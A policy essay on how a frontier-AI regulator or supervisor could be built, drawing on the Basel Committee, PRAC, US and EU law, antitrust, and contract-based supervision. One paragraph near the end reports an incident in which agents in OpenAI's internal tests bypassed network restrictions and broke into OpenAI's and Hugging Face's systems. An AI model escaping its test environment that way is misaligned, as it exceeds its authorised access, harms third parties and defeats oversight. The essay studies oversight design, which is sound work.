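Basel deals with thousands of banks and PRAC with hundreds of drug companies, but an American frontier AI body might deal with only five or six companies. If it had a budget of $100 million and five members paid equal shares, it would lose $20 million and perhaps a fifth of its staff when one left. Everyone at the body would know this, so a member wouldn't need to threaten to leave to have influence.

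Having so few companies could make capture less likely if they disagree. Young found that conflict between businesses makes lobbying less effective, and AI companies disagree about a lot. Meta opposed the standards body that Google wanted, and Anthropic and Brockman have given political money to opposing sides. But all developers would gain from cheaper tests and longer deadlines, and on those points a regulator might hear only one opinion.

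Few people know how to test frontier models, and most of them work for the companies that build them. *The Distributional Consequences of International Finance* (Lall 2014) describes how regulators naturally turn to the few people who understand their subject. Those people hear about new rules first and often help draft them. By the time anyone else gets involved, so much work has gone into the draft that nobody wants to start again.

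Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have this advantage in their own Standards Authority. Its rules might be too weak, but the three companies might also agree on tests that they can easily afford and a small competitor can't, much as Stigler's established firms used the state to keep out newcomers. Young found that lobbying sometimes made Basel II stricter, but whether that counts against capture depends on whose costs went up and whether the public got any safety in return.

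An international body would have the national champion problem as well. In Altman's forum, American officials would negotiate over rules for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which their government sees as national assets. If they behaved like the regulators in the Frankfurt study, they would accept limits that affected all developers equally and resist any that hurt the American ones most. Any forum that needed unanimous agreement would then struggle to correct a danger specific to one country's models.

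PRAC also has a legal right to companies' data, while testers in Britain and the United States still depend largely on companies' consent for access to new models. A tester who publishes a harsh report might receive the next model late and have less time to examine it. Testers would then learn to be tactful, even if nobody offered or accepted a favour.

### Safeguards

Most proposals try to break one of these links. The Basel Committee and PRAC have tried several of the proposals, but nobody has measured how much capture each prevents.

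| Safeguard | Basel Committee | PRAC |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the jobs of writing and applying standards | Mostly: national authorities apply the standards, and foreign experts review their rules | Partly: a different committee recommends approval of new medicines |
| A compulsory levy | No: central banks pay for the secretariat through the Bank for International Settlements | Yes: EU law sets the fees |
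| Public-interest seats | No | Yes: one member for patients and one for health professionals |
| Published reasons | Partly: it publishes drafts and comments, but no minutes | Yes: the agency publishes agendas, minutes and recommendations |
| Limits on job moves | Left to each member's country | Yes, mainly before and during membership |

The Council on Foreign Relations experts proposed in July 2026 that separate bodies write the standards, run the testing infrastructure and evaluate the models. A company that influenced the people who wrote the cyber test would still face evaluators who worked for someone else. Companies could even supply computers for the testing without choosing the pass mark. But the separate bodies may all hire from the same small group of experts, and when a dangerous model slips through, each can blame the others. Separation also does little to fix a weak standard,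 because even an honest evaluator can only apply the test it has.

A compulsory levy is probably the easiest safeguard to justify. If a statute fixes the amount and a public agency collects it, a company can't punish the body by withholding its share. The levy should also build up a reserve, because with so few developers, one bankruptcy or merger could sharply reduce the body's income. EMA's fees show that a regulator can rely on industry money without letting companies bargain over each payment, but not that the money has no effect.

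Public-interest seats are weaker than they look. The two members who hold them on the 37-member PRAC can raise questions the others have overlooked, but they can't win a vote alone, and many patients' organisations take donations from drug companies. Igan and Lambert would go further and give groups with different interests, such as customers and smaller firms, the same information as the industry, a place in the negotiations, and the right to go to court. For AI, those groups might include hospitals, power companies and others that would suffer in a cyberattack. They would need paid technical staff to do more than listen to the developers in most meetings.

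Igan and Lambert also want regulators to publish how they reached each decision, after a delay if necessary. The record would include minutes, data and models, meetings with lobbyists, and an explanation of how the lobbyists' views affected the result. Researchers could then study the Basel Committee without relying on leaks to a magazine. An AI body would have to keep some details of its tests secret. It could still publish who had asked for a change and what reasons it had accepted, which is most of the information a critic needs to distinguish capture from the correction of a mistake.

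Limits on job moves are the hardest to apply. The Frankfurt study gives some support for them, since regulators with a background in large banks were the most protective of large banks. But if an AI body refused to hire anyone who had worked for a leading developer in the past three years, it might have trouble finding people who could do the tests. It could instead hire such people and keep them away from decisions about their old employer, as EMA does with some of its experts. It could also pay them to wait a year or two before returning to the industry. Without that pay, many good candidates would refuse the job, because in two years away from frontier models they would lose much of the knowledge that made them worth hiring.

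## Whether a standing body's decisions bind

Neither the Basel Committee nor PRAC can order a company to do anything. Banks follow Basel standards because national authorities turn them into law, and drug companies follow PRAC's advice because other EU bodies turn it into decisions. A country can delay a Basel standard for years or change it before adopting it, but no EU country can opt out of a Commission decision on a medicine.

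### Basel III in 2026

The Basel Committee wanted its members to apply the final part of Basel III from January 2023. The EU began in January 2025, but the European Commission has postponed the market-risk part twice, the second time to January 2027. Britain will start on 1 January 2027 but delay the new rules on internal models for market risk until 2028, according to HM Treasury.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026) explains that Britain delayed the standards partly because nobody knew when other major countries would adopt them, and partly to protect competitiveness and growth. White and Tabahriti report that the Bank of England also wanted a better idea of what the United States would do under President Trump. The extra year for market-risk models needed a change in legislation (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026), so the regulator could not make even this postponement on its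 own.

American regulators first proposed their version of the Basel text in July 2023. The proposal went beyond that text in places and would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) attributes the proposal's failure to opposition from Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors.

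The replacement proposal, which regulators published on 19 March 2026, would lower capital requirements instead. Staff estimate cuts of 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for the next group and 7.8% for smaller ones, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). The agencies say in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) that capital would still be substantially higher than before the 2008 crisis.

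The new version is stricter than Basel in one respect. Under the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), the largest banks could no longer use their own models for credit risk, whereas the Committee only limited their use. For most other banks, the risk weight on company loans would fall from 100% to 95%. A bank with $100 billion of such loans would need $7.6 billion of capital at the 8% minimum, down from $8 billion.

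Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote on the bank capital rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*). The Board scheduled the vote for 10 December (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*), almost four years after the Committee's start date for the rules.

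Peer review hasn't prevented any of this. It helped with details in Britain, where the regulator closed an exemption while foreign reviewers were examining its rules, but it has done less when a government wanted to keep a rule that departed from the standard. In 2014 the Committee gave the EU the second-lowest of its four grades, partly because the EU exempted banks' derivatives with many ordinary companies from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption when it adopted the final Basel III rules ten years later. Reviewers also can't do much about a country that hasn't finished its rules, because they have no final rules to grade.

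An international AI standard would probably face the same problem. If a government thought testing rules put its developers at a disadvantage, it could wait to see what others did, and the others might be waiting too.

### How PRAC's advice becomes binding

After PRAC finishes a safety referral, its recommendation takes one of three routes.

| Medicines under review | Who considers the recommendation | What makes the result binding |
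|---|---|---|
| At least one has EU-wide approval | CHMP | A Commission decision |
| All have national approval, and the countries agree | A coordination group of national regulators | Each country carries out the agreement |
| All have national approval, and the countries disagree | The same group, by majority vote | A Commission decision that binds every country |

In an urgent review, PRAC has 60 days to make a recommendation and the next body has 30 days to respond. If the Commission has to decide, it shows national governments a draft decision, which a large enough majority of them can block. Companies have good reason to comply with the final decision because the Commission can fine them up to 5% of their EU turnover for breaking certain obligations on a medicine with EU-wide approval, and regulators can take the medicine off the market.

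CHMP and the coordination group may reject PRAC's advice, but they must explain their scientific reasons in writing. They appear to reject it rarely, though there doesn't seem to be a published count. In two of the best-known cases, they chose a milder measure than PRAC recommended.

In one case, in January 2014, PRAC recommended suspending the osteoporosis medicine strontium ranelate after trials found about four extra serious heart problems and four extra blood clots for every 1,000 patients treated for a year. The next month CHMP accepted PRAC's account of the risks but kept the medicine available to patients who had no alternative and no history of heart disease, as long as doctors monitored them.

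The other case was hydroxyethyl starch. In January 2018 PRAC recommended suspending it, and a majority of the coordination group agreed. The Commission then asked whether some patients needed the product and whether further safeguards might work. After a second review PRAC still recommended suspension, but this time the coordination group chose to keep the product on the market, with the restrictions that doctors later broke.

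An AI law could copy the duty to explain fairly easily. If a minister rejected a committee's advice to hold back a model, the public could read both the committee's reasons and the minister's. The advice still wouldn't be binding, but it would be harder to ignore quietly.

### What Congress may delegate

An American AI body would need Congress to grant its powers, and under the nondelegation doctrine the statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the body. This requirement is easy to satisfy in practice. The Supreme Court hasn't struck down a law for giving an agency too much power since 1935, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld a broad scheme for funding phone and internet services.

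Courts are stricter with private bodies. A private company helped run the funding scheme in the 2025 case, but the Court stressed that the company worked under the agency, which made the decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had a chance to review the expulsion. If Congress let a private standards body stop a model's release, Congress would be wise to let a federal agency review the order before it took effect. In an emergency, the agency might have to complete its review within hours.

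The major questions doctrine can limit bodies that rely on older laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency could claim a power of great economic and political importance. An agency that tried to license frontier models under a general consumer protection law would probably lose in court. A new statute that expressly allowed licensing would avoid the problem.

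For forty years before *Loper Bright* (2024), courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. Suppose a statute covers every "new frontier model", and a developer argues that its latest release is only an update. The agency's view may persuade the judge, but the judge no longer has to accept it. Congress can still give the agency discretion by writing that a model is new if the agency finds that the model's abilities have changed significantly. Courts would then check whether the agency stayed within that power and had good reasons, which is a much easier test for the agency to pass.

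### Who can dismiss the members

For most of the past century, Congress could bar the president from dismissing members of regulatory commissions except for reasons such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held by 6 votes to 3 that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and it overruled the 1935 case that had allowed the protection.

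The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now likely remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will. The Court's reasoning covers officials who use executive power, which includes making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases within the agency and suing in federal court. Most people would want an AI regulator to have these powers.

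On the same day, the Court protected a Federal Reserve governor whom President Trump had tried to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service reads the ruling as upholding the governors' legal protection because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as resting on the narrower ground that the administration hadn't let the governor argue her case. Either way, a new AI body would have no comparable tradition to rely on.

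In the United States, Congress will therefore struggle to give an AI body both binding power and independence from the president. It may still be able to protect members of a purely advisory committee from being fired by the president, because advice is probably not executive power, but it probably can't do the same for a committee that can stop a release.

The Congressional Research Service suggests partial substitutes, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. Suppose an AI commission had seven members, four of them from the president's party, and needed five votes to relax a safety duty. At least one member of the other party would have to agree. But the president could dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. The remaining four couldn't relax the duty, and they couldn't tighten it either if that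 also took five votes.

### The Meroni limit in Europe

EU law presents a different obstacle to binding decisions. In the *Meroni* case of 1958, the European Court of Justice ruled on private bodies that ran a scheme for sharing the cost of scrap metal among steel companies. It held that a European institution could delegate clearly defined executive tasks, subject to supervision, but not broad discretion over policy. The doctrine helps explain why the European Medicines Agency gives opinions and leaves final decisions to the Commission.

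The court has since allowed agencies more room. In 2014 it upheld the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to ban short selling (betting that prices will fall) when markets are under serious threat. The court accepted this power because legislation set out when the agency could act, which factors it had to consider and how long a ban could last. An EU agency could perhaps suspend a frontier model on similar terms. Its power would be harder to defend if the law simply told it to decide how much AI risk Europe should accept.

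The AI Act largely avoids the problem because the AI Office is part of the Commission, which can use its own powers. But the Commission also negotiates trade deals and promotes European industry, so its officials may find it harder to ignore those interests than an independent agency would.

### Executive orders

A president who can't wait for Congress can issue an executive order telling federal agencies what to do, for example to buy AI only from developers that let the government test their models. But the order can't create new duties for companies unless the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. The Supreme Court made this clear in 1952, when it blocked President Truman's takeover of steel mills during the Korean War.

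Presidents therefore turn to older statutes. President Biden's October 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on very large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that another emergency statute didn't allow the president to impose tariffs. A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that using the Defense Production Act to order companies to slow AI development would similarly stretch that law, because Congress wrote it to make factories produce more.

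An executive order is a poor foundation for a standing body, because the next president can abolish the body on their first day in office. Officials had a stronger basis for restricting Fable 5 in June 2026, because they used export controls, which Congress has authorised. However, using those controls to restrict access to a model was new.

### When companies agree among themselves

Companies can also bind themselves, but rivals that agree to hold back may break antitrust law. In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that the industry had to improve its models more slowly. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), Altman agreed, Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", and Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details needed work.

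On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that these statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have needed more than evidence that rivals behaved alike, and executives can praise the same idea in public without promising each other anything. The case could still be expensive for the companies, because successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

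A signed agreement to slow down would supply the evidence this suit may lack. The companies would then have to defend the agreement as reasonable, and citing safety may not be enough. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. It held that antitrust law doesn't let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful.

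Courts are more tolerant of technical standards, which often help customers, provided that companies don't use them to keep out rivals. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a maker of plastic electrical pipe pursue a case against a steel competitor after the steel industry had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote the plastic product down. An agreement to run the same cyber test is therefore much safer legally than one to delay new models by six months, and both are safer if outsiders can vote.

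Government supervision can also help protect a body's decisions from antitrust challenges. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that investors couldn't bring an antitrust case over certain share sales that the SEC already regulated closely. In 2015 it refused immunity to a North Carolina dental board, run mostly by practising dentists, because the state didn't actively supervise it. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be closer to the dental board's position. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal antitrust exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators.

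### Supervision by contract

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to give an outsider real power before any law requires it. They ask who inside a company can reject a decision, who outside it can, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. In the first of three stages, each developer would publish who can stop which actions, who was responsible for each major decision, and how long its models took to build and to check. A contract would then let an outsider stop certain actions, and a statute would eventually replace the contract.

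Anthropic has promised independent evaluators the same access as its employees and has compared this to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervisors also have independent funding, a known series of escalating measures and the power to act. An evaluator with only inside access and the right to publish is closer to an auditor.

Their supervisor would have a team inside each company, paid from a pooled fund that an independent body managed. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the company's board, and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could stop training runs above a set amount of compute, the release of models above a set level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment.

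The last item comes from a real incident. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its importance only after an audit in July. A supervisor with the power to stop the tests would have had to recognise the danger sooner than OpenAI's staff did.

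A body's powers also don't help if it doesn't use them. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had broad legal powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them. It had expressed concerns for years, but it never took the strongest step before the bank collapsed in March 2023. FINMA said afterwards that it needed better tools. It couldn't fine a bank, for example, so it had few options between a stern letter and measures that might start a panic. An AI supervisor whose only power was to halt a release might also hesitate because it had no milder option.

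### Whether a developer could walk away

Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an encouraging precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks supervised one another through their clearing house. It inspected members rumoured to be unsound and suspended or expelled any that failed. Leaving was unattractive because a bank outside the clearing house had more trouble settling payments, and its depositors might withdraw their money on hearing that it had left.

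An AI developer might find it much easier to leave. Suppose a supervisor blocks a model's release for six months, and the developer expects the model to earn $1 billion a month. If the contract's exit fee is $500 million, the developer gains $5.5 billion by paying it and releasing the model. If the developer would also lose cloud computing, insurance and customers worth $8 billion, it would do better to wait.

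The contract could set a higher charge, but American courts generally won't enforce a sum meant to punish a breach rather than compensate for it. The damage from a dangerous release would fall mostly on the public, and nobody could estimate it well in advance. A better contract would require a year's notice of withdrawal and keep any existing stop in force during that year. The independent body could then ask a court to block the release. The body would have to act quickly, because a court can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

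Rosenbacke and colleagues accept most of this. They expect a contract to be weakest when it matters most, because a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business. If the developers arranged these conditions together, though, a company that left the contract could accuse them of an illegal boycott. The contract would also bind only its members, so its stops would take effect only once enough developers had signed.

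A developer can withdraw an auditor's access more easily than it can back out of a signed agreement. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog notes that METR's employee-level access at Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could narrow it once an audit threatened to limit training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have access by law. Under a contract, a standing body could build up a trained team and a record of decisions while legislators worked on a statute, but the first developer with several billion dollars at stake could probably get out of the contract. Three of the four people behind the proposal disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

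### Appeals, votes and overrides

The more a body can force companies to do, the more important it is that others can correct it. Drug companies can ask PRAC to re-examine many of its recommendations and can challenge the Commission's final decision in court. A patient who thinks PRAC was too lenient has no comparable right. AI appeals would tend to favor companies in the same way, because a company whose release is stopped has an obvious reason to appeal, while the people a released model might harm don't yet know they will be affected. Rosenbacke and colleagues would partly correct this by requiring that the supervisor record its decisions not to act and that someone review them.

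Published votes also help. The Federal Reserve approved its March 2026 capital proposals by 6 votes to 1 in a public meeting. It posted the staff's memo and statements from five members on the page for its *Open Board Meeting on March 19, 2026* (2026). Michael Barr, who voted against, said the proposals "would harm the resilience of banks and the U.S. financial system". Readers can therefore see who disagreed and why, whereas the Basel Committee decides by consensus and usually doesn't reveal this.

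Legislatures can keep a right to overrule a standing body. The European Parliament can block a delegated act by itself, but Congress can't do the same because the Supreme Court banned single-chamber vetoes in 1983. Under the Congressional Review Act, both chambers must pass a resolution to cancel a rule, and the president must sign it unless Congress overrides a veto. Congress had canceled only one rule this way before 2017, then canceled 16 in 2017 and 2018, after a change of president. Congress therefore mostly uses this power against the previous administration's rules, and it is little use against a body that the current president supports.

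None of this fully answers the objection that experts shouldn't decide how much danger everyone else must accept. In the dispute over strontium ranelate, for example, PRAC and CHMP accepted the same account of the risks but disagreed about whether patients should be able to take the medicine. Better data wouldn't have settled that disagreement, and no voter or elected legislator took part in either committee's decision.

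A legislature could set the acceptable level of risk and leave only the measurement to an expert committee. Congress might, for example, adopt Buhl and colleagues' illustrative ceiling of a one-in-ten-million chance per year of a disaster that kills 1,000 people. But nobody can measure such a small chance directly, so the committee's estimate would depend on its assumptions. If the committee changed those assumptions and its estimate for a model fell from five in ten million to one in ten million, it would have legalised the model without changing the ceiling. Legislators would need to see the assumptions and be able to challenge them, even if they left the calculations to the committee.

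Political control can also make rules too unstable to plan around. Barr led the 2023 attempt to raise American bank capital requirements, when he was the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision under President Biden. Bowman, whom President Trump chose for the same post, led the 2026 proposal to lower them. The policy changed after voters changed the president, which is how democratic accountability is supposed to work. But a bank that began preparing for the first proposal was preparing for rules that never took effect, and an AI developer would have little reason to redesign a model for a safety duty that it expected the next election to remove.
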